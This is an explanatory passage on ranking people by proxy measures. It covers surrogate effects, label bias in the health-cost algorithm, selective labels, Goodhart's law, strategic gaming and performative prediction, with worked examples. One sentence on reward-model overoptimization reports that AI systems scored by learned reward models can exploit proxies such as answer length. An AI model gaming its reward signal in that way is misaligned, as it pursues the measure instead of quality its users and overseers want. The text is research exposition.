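Without old records that include the long-term outcome, a company cannot build an index and has to rank people by the surrogate effect itself. Fernández-Loría and Loría use a simulation to examine how well this works when several unobserved traits influence both effects:

$$\text{surrogate effect} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde\gamma_i L_i, \qquad \text{benefit} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i L_i.$$

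Here $L_i$ is a person's level of trait $i$, and $\tilde\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the weights of that trait in the two effects. The weights are random but always positive, so every trait moves both effects in the same direction. The simulation varies the correlation among the traits and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of weights.

The surrogate effect tracks benefit well if either the traits or the log weights are highly correlated, whether there are two traits or six. If the traits are independent, how well it tracks benefit depends on how similar the weights are. As the number of independent traits grows, the correlation between the surrogate effect and benefit approaches $e^{\rho - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the log weights.

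| Correlation between the log weights | Correlation between surrogate effect and benefit | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 81% |

Even when the two sets of weights are unrelated, the ranking is better than random, because every weight is positive. The simulation deliberately leaves out traits that raise one effect and lower the other. For example, a sensational advert might attract many visits from people who enjoy browsing but put off people who were about to buy. Fernández-Loría and Loría consider surrogate effects generally unsuitable for ranking in such cases.

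A company with no data on the benefit cannot estimate any of these correlations, so Fernández-Loría and Loría offer five questions to answer in order.

1. Do the same traits plausibly govern both the surrogate effect and the benefit? If not, they don't recommend the surrogate.
2. Do those traits move both effects in the same direction? If not, they don't recommend it.
3. Does a single trait explain most of the variation in both effects? If so, the surrogate is probably reliable. If not, continue.
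4. Do people who have more of one trait tend to have more of the others? If so, they recommend the surrogate. If not, continue.
5. Are the traits that matter most for the surrogate effect also those that matter most for the benefit? If so, they recommend it, and otherwise they don't.

A negative answer means the theory gives no reason to trust the ranking, though the ranking may still be correct. For Finn and Gita, a pupil's distance from the college's required score matters a lot for the benefit but hardly at all for the gain in test score. If that distance is also unrelated to the other traits, the school would reach the fifth question and answer no.

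How useful these questions are depends on how much is known about the setting. Fernández-Loría and Loría answer the first three favourably for the Criteo data, arguing that interest in the product probably drives the advert's effects on both visits and conversions. That is plausible, and the ranking did turn out well. But Criteo disguised the users' features, so the same answers would have seemed equally plausible if the ranking had failed.

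### Using the effect of a different treatment

A company that has never sent a particular message has no trial from which to estimate its effect. In *Split-Treatment Analysis to Rank Heterogeneous Causal Effects for Prospective Interventions*, Xu, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) suggest using the effect of a different treatment instead. The message in their study recommends software that the company wants people to keep using. Some people try the software without any message, so the company can estimate from existing records how much trying it increases later use for each kind of person.

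The method splits the message's effect into two parts. Let $c(x)$ be the increase in the chance of trying the software when people with features $x$ get the message, and let $b_A(x)$ be the effect of trying it on later use. The benefit of the message is then

$$b(x) = c(x)\,b_A(x).$$

The company can estimate $b_A(x)$ from its records but not $c(x)$, so it ranks people by $b_A(x)$ alone. Xu, Mahajan and colleagues make three main assumptions. The message must affect later use only by getting people to try the software. No unrecorded trait may affect both whether people try it and how much they use it later. And the message must, on average, make people in the group the company selects more likely to try it.

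These assumptions do not guarantee a correct order. Suppose trying the software adds 10 days of later use for one person and 6 for another, and the message raises their chances of trying it by 10 and 30 percentage points. The message then adds 1.0 day for the first person and 1.8 for the second. This is the same problem as with Finn and Gita. The order is sure to be correct if the message is equally persuasive for everyone, or more persuasive for those who gain more from trying the software.

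Xu, Mahajan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with four groups whose true benefits were 10, 20, 30 and 40. The typical error in a person's estimated rank (1 to 4) was 0.1. An unrecorded trait that affected later use raised the error to 0.3. A message that discouraged people from trying the software raised it to 1.8 and reversed the order. The simulation did not include a message that persuaded some groups more than others.

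In a real test, Xu, Mahajan and colleagues ranked people with models trained on the records of 2.2 million users, then randomly sent the message to about two-thirds of another 1.1 million who had not used the software. The message increased the number of people who tried the software by 7.5%. The researchers split the users at different points in the ranking, and with their best model, the estimated effect was always larger above the split than below it.

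However, this comparison estimates the effect of trying the software, not the effect of the message. It essentially divides the message's impact on later use by its impact on the chance of trying the software, which removes any differences in how persuasive the message was. For the two people above, this gives $1.0/0.1 = 10$ and $1.8/0.3 = 6$, so it would confirm the ranking even though the second person gains more from the message.

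A company could fill this gap by running a small trial of the message and recording only who tries the software. People decide within days whether to try it, so the company could estimate $c(x)$ for a few broad groups long before it could observe anyone's later use. Multiplying each estimate by $b_A(x)$ would rank the second person first.

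## Recorded labels as stand-ins for need or merit

A hospital that wants to help its sickest patients, or a firm that wants to promote its best employees, has to rank people by need or merit rather than by the effect of an intervention. The trials above addressed the separate question of whether the neediest people also gain most. Neither organisation can observe need or merit directly, but both have records related to it, such as medical bills or managers' ratings. A model trained on these records learns to predict them, including their errors. Whether it still ranks people correctly depends more on whose records contain errors than on how many errors there are.

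### Errors that leave the order intact

Suppose that a share $p(x)$ of patients with features $x$ have an illness. The records miss a share $a$ of the true cases and wrongly show the illness in a share $b$ of healthy patients, and both rates are the same for everyone. (Here $b$ is an error rate, not a benefit.) The share of patients whose records show the illness is then

$$r(x) = (1 - a)\,p(x) + b\,[1 - p(x)] = b + (1 - a - b)\,p(x).$$

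This is a straight line in $p(x)$, and it slopes upwards whenever $a + b$ is below 1. In that case, a model that predicts the records perfectly ranks patients correctly, even if the records miss half the true cases. If $a + b$ equals 1, healthy and ill patients are equally likely to have the illness on record, so the records contain no information about who is ill. If $a + b$ is above 1, the order is reversed.

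With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the errors still shrink a 10-point gap between true rates of 50% and 40% to a 6-point gap between recorded rates of 40% and 34%. The hospital then needs about 2.6 times as many records to detect the gap equally reliably. If it wants to treat everyone with at least a 50% chance of illness, it must also know to set its cutoff at a recorded rate of 40%.

Errors of this kind do not mislead an organisation choosing between two models. The usual measure of how well a model ranks people on a yes-or-no fact is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that the AUC calculated from faulty records remains consistent with the true AUC when the error rates are constant. If 20% of recorded cases are false and 10% of people without a record are true cases, a true AUC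 of 0.80 is measured as 0.71. Every model's AUC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the model with the higher true AUC also has the higher measured AUC.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extends the result to some cases where error rates vary between people. The order stays correct if errors depend only on how likely the illness is, become more common as a case gets closer to 50–50, and do not shift towards missed cases as the illness becomes more likely. These conditions could fit a radiologist who misreads borderline scans more often than clear ones, but they do not fit billing records, where errors may depend on whether the patient can get to a doctor.

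Menon and colleagues also consider errors that are equally likely in both directions, with a rate that can vary between people but stays below 50%. Anyone who is more likely than not to be ill still appears so in the records, so selection at a cutoff of 50% is correct, but the order can change. A patient with a 45% chance of illness and a 5% error rate has a recorded chance of 45.5%. One with a 40% chance and a 40% error rate has a recorded chance of 48%, and is wrongly ranked above the first.

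### Lists that contain only some of the true cases

A register of diabetics contains few healthy people, but the people missing from it include both healthy people and undiagnosed diabetics. Computer scientists call this positive and unlabelled data. Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008), assume that the listed people are a random draw from all the true cases, so in the formula above $b$ is zero and the recorded rate is $(1 - a)\,p(x)$. A model trained to tell listed people from unlisted ones then underestimates every patient's probability of diabetes by the same factor. A hospital can still rank its patients correctly without knowing that factor, though it would need the factor to estimate how many of them have diabetes.

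The ranking can be correct even if the recorded cases are not a random draw from the true cases. If doctors find a larger share of the true cases among patients who are more likely to be ill, the recording rate rises with $p(x)$, and so does the product of the two, which is the probability that a patient has a recorded diagnosis. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) covers this weaker condition. The ranking can be wrong when doctors miss a larger share of the true cases among patients who are more likely to be ill.

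### When error rates differ between people

Suppose half of the patients at a rural clinic need extra care, but their records miss 40% of the true cases. At a city clinic, 40% need extra care and the records miss only 10%. With no false records, the recorded rates are

$$0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36,$$

so a model puts the city patients first. Write $c$ for the share of true cases that the records contain. When $p_i > p_j$ and there are no false records, the order survives only if

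$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} > \frac{c_j}{c_i}.$$

Need is 1.25 times as high at the rural clinic as at the city clinic, but the city clinic records 1.5 times as large a share of its true cases. The records therefore make need look higher at the city clinic, and collecting more records of the same kind would only make the hospital more certain of the wrong order.

The problem also can't be detected from the records alone. A recorded rate of 0.30 could come from a need of 0.5 with 60% of cases recorded, or from a need of 0.3 with every case recorded. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove more generally that when error rates can vary freely, no method can learn reliably from faulty labels without some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data.

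Differences of this kind are common. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so the same offence is more likely to end up on someone's record there than elsewhere. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model for preventing homelessness is trained on records of who used shelters and similar services. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that these records leave out people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. The model's developers count service use over a full 12 months so that the data include a winter, when most homeless people in the county go to a shelter at some point. Records of this kind would miss many more people in a warmer place.

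Managers' ratings have the same fault when some managers are stricter than others. If each manager applies one standard to their whole team, the firm can trust the order within each team but not between teams. Subtracting each manager's average rating would remove the difference in strictness, but also any real difference in average quality between the teams.

### The health-cost algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a faulty label. It examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million people a year. The study used the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic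 hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their later costs and medical records.

The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It does not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

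The algorithm predicted costs reasonably well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs were similar at other scores too. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. The error was using cost to measure illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' behaviour all reduce the care that Black patients get.

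To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction that replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No algorithm could be expected to reach the second figure, though people often quote it as the result of fixing the algorithm. The simulation uses patients' health in the year the algorithm is meant to predict. It also never replaces a healthier white patient with a sicker white one, as a ranking by illness would. In a second experiment, which gives a better guide, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on different labels and compared the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

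| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also captured 41% more of the illness, so the fairer model was also more accurate for a programme meant for the sickest. Doctors' judgement did much less to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be chance.

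The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Even the count of chronic conditions is a record that depends partly on diagnoses. The Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients, so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them. If the count misses more of the Black patients' illnesses than the white patients', the true gap is larger than the study found.

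*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an audit that separates two reasons why a score can understate one group's illness. It used synthetic data released by Obermeyer's team and converted the cost score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. On average the prediction was almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions against an actual 1.36. But it was 0.78 conditions too low for a large group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high for healthier groups.

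About half of the Black patients' records fell into that underestimated group, compared with a third of the white patients'. This explains part of the racial gap and need not damage the ranking, because a score that pulls everyone towards the average can still keep them in order. The rest of the gap does damage the ranking, because within the same group the score underestimated Black patients by 0.61 conditions more than white patients. A model trained on health instead of cost had no detectable racial gap within any group, although a small overall gap remained. Modenesi and colleagues also found that a model trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 relative to men, a problem that a check on race alone would miss.

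### Why an accurate predictor can make the ranking worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding features can make a model worse when the label is faulty. Developers usually include every feature they have because they assume extra information can't hurt. The paper's main example is a model that courts use to judge whether a defendant will offend again, trained on whether past defendants were arrested again.

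Suppose, for example, that half the people in each of two areas have an 80% chance of offending in any year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police arrest 90% of offenders in the first area but only 30% in the second. One model's only input is whether a person was arrested last year, while a second model also uses the person's area.

| Person | True chance of offending | Predicted chance of arrest, from record and area | Predicted chance of arrest, from record alone |
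|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest last year, heavily policed area | 68% | 61% | 51% |
| Arrest last year, lightly policed area | 68% | 20% | 51% |
| No arrest last year, heavily policed area | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| No arrest last year, lightly policed area | 47% | 14% | 21% |

Including the area makes a model's predictions of *arrest* much more accurate, but it makes the model rank people wrongly by their chance of offending. The model places someone with a 35% chance of offending above someone with a 68% chance. The simpler model gives some people the same score, but it never places a less likely offender above a more likely one. Among people with no arrest, using the area reverses the order. A clean record is stronger evidence that someone hasn't offended where the police catch nearly everyone, so people with clean records there are less likely to offend than those in the other area, but more likely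 to be arrested.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the recorded one, $Z$ the feature in question and $X$ the other features. Developers should leave $Z$ out if

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)$$

have opposite signs, meaning that among people with the same $X$, the feature goes with more of one outcome and less of the other. They prove that when the prediction is linear in $Z$, leaving it out then reduces the average squared error in predicting the true outcome. The proof concerns the size of the errors, not the order of the scores, but their case studies find the same pattern in rankings. If the record differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features, extra features do no harm on average.

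Developers can calculate the covariance with the record but not with the truth. The first case study uses 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, with real data on age, earlier arrests, policing and later arrests, but simulated data on later offending. Adding the level of policing made the ranking worse when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than otherwise similar people, and better when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to do so. Developers cannot tell from the arrest data which assumption is right.

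The second case study has a measure of the true outcome. It uses the synthetic health data to train two models of future cost, one with 150 features and one with only the 128 that describe current health. The smaller model leaves out past costs, age, sex and race. For every programme size, ranking by the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. Past cost presumably predicts future cost very well, which is why a model that includes it ranks people by spending instead of illness.

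### Outcomes recorded only for people chosen earlier

Some records are missing because of an earlier decision. A court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if a judge released that defendant, and a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan. Researchers call these *selective labels*. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and others formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical statisticians had studied a closely related problem, which they call verification bias, since at least 1983. For example, a hospital that gives the definitive test only to patients who already look ill can misjudge how accurate a cheaper test is.

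Suppose 40 of every 100 younger defendants would miss a hearing if released, and 25 of every 100 older ones. The judge talks to each defendant and notices things that the file leaves out, such as a supportive family. She releases the 50 most reliable younger defendants, and 10 of them miss their hearing. She also releases 95 of the older ones, and 24 of them miss theirs. The recorded rates are 20% for the younger group and 25% for the older one, so a model trained on them ranks the groups in the wrong order, and the records become more misleading as the judge gets better at spotting reliable people.

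Without further assumptions, the court can calculate only a range for each group. Among the younger defendants, 10 of 100 missed a hearing and 50 have unknown outcomes, so the true rate is between 10% and 60%. For the older defendants, it is between 24% and 29%. The ranges overlap, so the data do not show which group misses hearings more often. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar result for comparisons between algorithms and human decision makers. When the judge knows more than the file contains, the data may give only a range. Exact answers require assuming that the judge's choices are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same file, and that people with every kind of file have some chance of release.

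A model used to make decisions can also prevent the collection of evidence that would correct it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a simple case in which the model accepts only one kind of applicant, all of whom turn out well. Training on those applicants pushes the model towards its most extreme setting, because the data include no outcomes for rejected applicants.

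Missing outcomes also differ in whether they exist. A patient whom a hospital never tests still either has the disease or doesn't, but a loan that a bank never made has no repayment history. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a second model to fill in the missing outcomes in both cases. This method is only as good as the second model's predictions for people unlike those in its training data.

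Hospitals try to predict whether patients will recover after a cardiac arrest, but if doctors withdraw life support, nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken up. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines this problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes asking experts to judge what would have happened, and keeps their judgements separate from observed outcomes when testing a model. This separation is wise because experts who share the treating doctors' pessimism would reinforce that pessimism.

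Real outcomes are better where an organisation can get them. A bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who defaults, though it would lose money on those who do. A court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random, but if it assigns cases to judges at random, the most lenient judge's records will include outcomes for many people whom a stricter judge would have detained.

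### Remedies and what they cost

Checking a sample by hand is the most direct way to find out whether error rates differ. In the example of the two clinics, the hospital could estimate what share of true cases each clinic records, then divide each recorded rate by that share:

$$0.30/0.6 = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.36/0.9 = 0.4.$$

Correcting for each case's chance of being on record restores the correct order. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) builds this correction into the training of a model by weighting each recorded case according to that chance.

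The correction can keep people in the right order even when the estimated recording rates are slightly wrong. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) shows that if each estimated rate is within a fraction $\rho$ of the true one, the correction can reverse two people only if the higher need is no more than $(1 + \rho)/(1 - \rho)$ times the lower. For the two clinics the ratio is 1.25, so estimates within 11% of the true rates are accurate enough. Getting that close would take thorough examinations of roughly 400 rural and 90 city patients, while training a new model on correct labels would probably take many more. This saving in examinations depends on each clinic missing the same share of every kind of true case.

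Auditors can check fewer labels by focusing on those where errors matter most. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) tests this on LinkedIn job postings that an AI model had labelled. The procedure samples postings according to how likely the model was to flag them and whether it did. After 350 checks, missed cases accounted for 91% of the bias, so further checks should focus on unflagged postings. Another 300 checks did not change the conclusion. Small samples can also help an organisation choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used 1,024 patients from the health-cost data to identify the least biased of the three labels.

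Combining several records works well when their faults differ, as with the health-cost algorithm, where a mixture of health and cost removed most of the bias. It would help little if every record required a visit to the same inaccessible clinic. Records can also be used to check one another, as Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) explain in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*. Suppose a blood test depends on how ill people are and on nothing else that differs between two groups. If people in the two groups have the same score but different average test results, then equally ill people in the two groups must be getting different scores. Equal test results are weaker evidence that the score has no such bias, because a noisy test could hide a real gap.

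This reasoning needs at least one record that is free of the suspected fault. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical models before use, sets three requirements for such a record: it must not be derived from the label the model was trained to predict, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the data used to build the model. The rank correlation between score and need must be at least 0.70. This is a modest standard, because if both are normally distributed, a score that only just passes puts about three pairs in four in the right order. When no record meets the requirements, the framework treats the result as information rather than as a pass or fail.

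An organisation with no independent measure of the true outcome has to reason about how its records were produced. Mhasawade and colleagues use causal diagrams to show whether group membership affects the record only through the true outcome or also by another route, such as access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend simulating the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions. Both methods require expert knowledge of the setting, and the data cannot confirm the assumptions.

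A simple calculation may still settle whether the assumptions matter. The city clinic's recorded rate is 1.2 times the rural clinic's, so the recorded order is wrong if the share of true cases that the city clinic records is more than 1.2 times the rural clinic's share. Staff who know both clinics may be able to judge whether a difference that large is likely. If the recorded rates had differed by a factor of five, few would believe that missed diagnoses explained the whole gap.

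## What happens when the proxy is selected on hard or people respond to it

A hospital that suspects errors in its records might try to guard against them by helping only the patients with the very highest scores. Whether this works depends on how the errors are distributed at the top of the list, and on whether the scores still track illness once people know how the hospital uses them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that stops tracking its target once someone uses it as a goal.

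If a proxy ranks everyone correctly, selecting harder does no harm, because choosing fewer people from the top can only raise their average on the true target. Selection can do harm only if the ranking was imperfect to begin with, or if the relation between the proxy and the target changes once the proxy is in use.

### How much selection loses when the order is imperfect

Suppose the proxy score and the true target are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation $\rho$. People with a score of $s$ then average $\rho s$ on the true target, so the average true target of any group selected by score is $\rho$ times its average score. The next table uses $\rho = 0.5$.

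| Share selected | Average score | Average true target | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

The people selected will, on average, fall short of what their scores suggest, and the gap grows as selection gets stricter. But their average true target still rises at every step.

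The score becomes less useful for choosing within the selected group. Among the top 1%, its correlation with the true target is only about 0.18. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when errors are normally distributed, this correlation falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.

Their result assumes that the error is unrelated to the true target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop that assumption. Let the score be the true target plus an error, where the target has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$. For a high threshold $m$, people who score above it have an average true target of about

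$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,m.$$

This keeps rising with $m$ as long as $a + c$ is positive, meaning that the score and the target are positively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. So with normal distributions, a proxy that ranks people better than chance overall does not become harmful among the highest scorers.

### When harder selection lowers the true value

The average true target can fall if the target declines at high scores, as it does when scores extend past the point of greatest benefit, or if a few errors are very large. Suppose 10,000 applicants have merit spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each score equals the applicant's merit, except that a clerical error adds 1,000 points to the scores of ten random applicants.

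| Number selected | Average merit |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 75.0 |
| 1,000 | 94.6 |
| 300 | 96.9 |
| 100 | 94.6 |
| 20 | 75.0 |
| 10 | 50.0 |

The ten slips hardly matter when the employer selects 300 people, but if it selects only ten, it selects only the slips and does no better than choosing at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version. Let $V$ be the true target and $X$ the error, so the score is $V + X$. The theorem has four assumptions.

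- $V$ and $X$ are independent.
- $V$ has a finite mean.
- $X$ is *subexponential*, which means that when two independent errors add up to a very large number, it is almost always because one of them is very large. Power-law errors have this property and normal errors do not.
- Very large errors are much more common than very large true targets. Formally, $t^p P(V > t)/P(X > t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, for some $p > 1$.

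It follows that

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid V + X \ge t] = E[V].$$

Under extreme selection, the people selected are no better on average than the whole population. They cannot be worse if the error is independent of the target, because people with a higher target value are always at least as likely to clear any threshold. If moderate selection does better than random selection, harder selection must eventually undo the improvement.

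Strict selection on a score can fail even when the score correlates highly with merit. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, merit is spread evenly over a fixed range, the error follows a power law, and the correlation between score and merit is above 0.99. The average merit of the people selected still falls back to the population average, but only when selection is very strict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with errors of this kind and a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than about 14% of people may be counterproductive. That limit would be far too cautious with normal errors, where selecting the top 1% works better than selecting the top 10% even at a correlation of 0.5.

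The shape of the target's distribution matters too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the known cases: selection remains useful when extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, and becomes useless or harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common. For example, if a few entrepreneurs would gain hugely from a grant, a very high score may well reflect a large true gain.

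Selection can do worse than a lottery only if the error depends on the target. If the clerk's ten slips had all been in the files of applicants with merit below 10, the top ten would have an average merit of about 5. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which people with low true targets tend to have the largest errors, and harder selection lowers the average true target to its minimum. An employer usually cannot tell from the scores alone which case it is in, but it can check the highest scorers' files before acting on the scores.

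### Four ways the relation can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four variants, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* variant, selecting on a proxy also selects for noise, as in the normal case above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone and suggests using Bayesian statistics to correct for the noise, which means pulling each score towards the average according to how unreliable it is. If all the scores are equally unreliable, the correction makes the estimates more accurate but leaves the order unchanged. If reliability varies, it can also improve the order. Suppose the average is 50, one student scores 80 on a single test, and another averages 78 over ten tests. If half the variance in a single test is noise, the corrected scores are 65 and about 75, so the second student should rank higher.

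In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches scores where the usual relation between proxy and target no longer holds. A short vocabulary test may rank most children well, but among those who get nearly every word right, differences in score may reflect carelessness more than vocabulary.

In the *causal* variant, the decision maker's own action breaks the relation between proxy and target. Suppose a health system ranks patients by their number of clinic visits, because sicker people visit more, and then opens a new clinic in one district. Visits rise there, and the district's patients move up the list without being any sicker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar failure in learned reward models, which score the answers of AI systems. Informative answers tend to be long, but selecting longer answers does not necessarily yield better ones.

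In the *adversarial* variant, other people change the proxy for their own ends. For example, a college that ranks applicants by grades gives them a reason to take easier classes (*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, 2025). The damage to the ranking depends on who can change their score and how hard it is for them to do so.

### Who changes their score, and at what cost

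*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, Contestant, can then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant will make any change that turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. For instance, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can buy many books and never read them.

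If everyone faces the same costs, Jury can allow for the changes. Suppose each extra point costs 0.1, so that anyone less than 20 points below the cutoff will climb to it. A school that wants applicants whose original score is above 60 can publish a cutoff of 80, and it will admit exactly those applicants. But everyone who started between 60 and 80 now scores exactly 80, so the order among them is lost. They also bore the cost of raising their scores and may have learned nothing by doing so.

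Anticipating such changes can prevent most of the accuracy loss they cause. In simulations with spam data, *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) found that gaming cut an ordinary model's accuracy from 81% to about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that correctly anticipated the gaming was about 80% accurate. To anticipate the changes, Jury has to know their costs, and Hardt and colleagues prove that for some kinds of cost, finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable.

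The calculation changes when every extra point is worth something, as when a lender offers more credit for a higher score. Suppose each point is worth $w$ and raising a score by $m$ points through gaming costs $\tfrac{1}{2}cm^2$. The best choice is then $m = w/c$. If $c$ is the same for everyone, all scores rise equally and the order stays the same. The next table shows two people, Iris and Hugo, whose original scores are correct. It uses $w = 10$, and $c$ is 2.5 times as large for Hugo as for Iris.

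| Person | Original score | Cost $c$ | Points added | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 68 | 2.5 | 4 | 72 |
| Iris | 64 | 1 | 10 | 74 |

Iris overtakes Hugo because she gains 6 points on him and he was only 4 ahead. If the lender halved the reward per point, Hugo would add 2 points and Iris 5, and Hugo would stay ahead by 70 to 69. As with confounded estimates, the order stays the same only if the original gap is larger than the number of points the person behind gains on the person ahead.

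The new order would be correct if the added points reflected real improvement. For example, if Iris gained her 10 points by studying for an exam, she would now know more than Hugo. Gaming without improvement can also make a ranking more accurate when it is easiest for the people the decision maker wants to select, because willingness to game is then a sign of the desired trait.

### Scores that change what they predict

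A prediction can also change its target when nobody is trying to game it. If a navigation app predicts that one road will be fast, it sends drivers there and slows the road down. *Performative Prediction* (2020) provides the standard framework. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using the model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its error on a case $z$. A model is *performatively stable* if

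$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

so that refitting it on the data it produced would return the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the smallest error on the data that its own use produces. A model can be stable without being optimal, and optimal without being stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the framework includes strategic classification as a special case.

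A ranking may never settle if its model is refitted each year to new records. Suppose a health programme can serve only one of two equally large groups at a time. The risk of going to hospital is 30% in group A and 20% in group B without the programme, and 15% and 10% with it. The programme serves group A first, so the next records show risks of 15% for A and 20% for B. The refitted model ranks B first, and the programme moves to B. The next records show 30% for A and 10% for B, so the model ranks A first again, and the order keeps reversing every year.

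Choosing group A in four years out of five, at random, would be stable because both groups would then have an average risk of 18%. But always choosing group A would be better, because it would lower the average risk across both groups to 17.5%. The cycle happens because the records mix risk with the effect of the programme. If the agency records who got help and predicts each group's risk *without* the programme, group A stays first every year.

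### Evidence from eligibility scores

Governments that cannot observe people's incomes often rank households by a score based on housing, possessions and family size. Colombia used such a score, from 0 for the poorest to 100, and gave subsidised health insurance to urban families with 47 or less. The government explained the formula to municipal officials in 1997. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people and found that a sharp excess of families appeared just below the cutoff from 1998 and grew over time.

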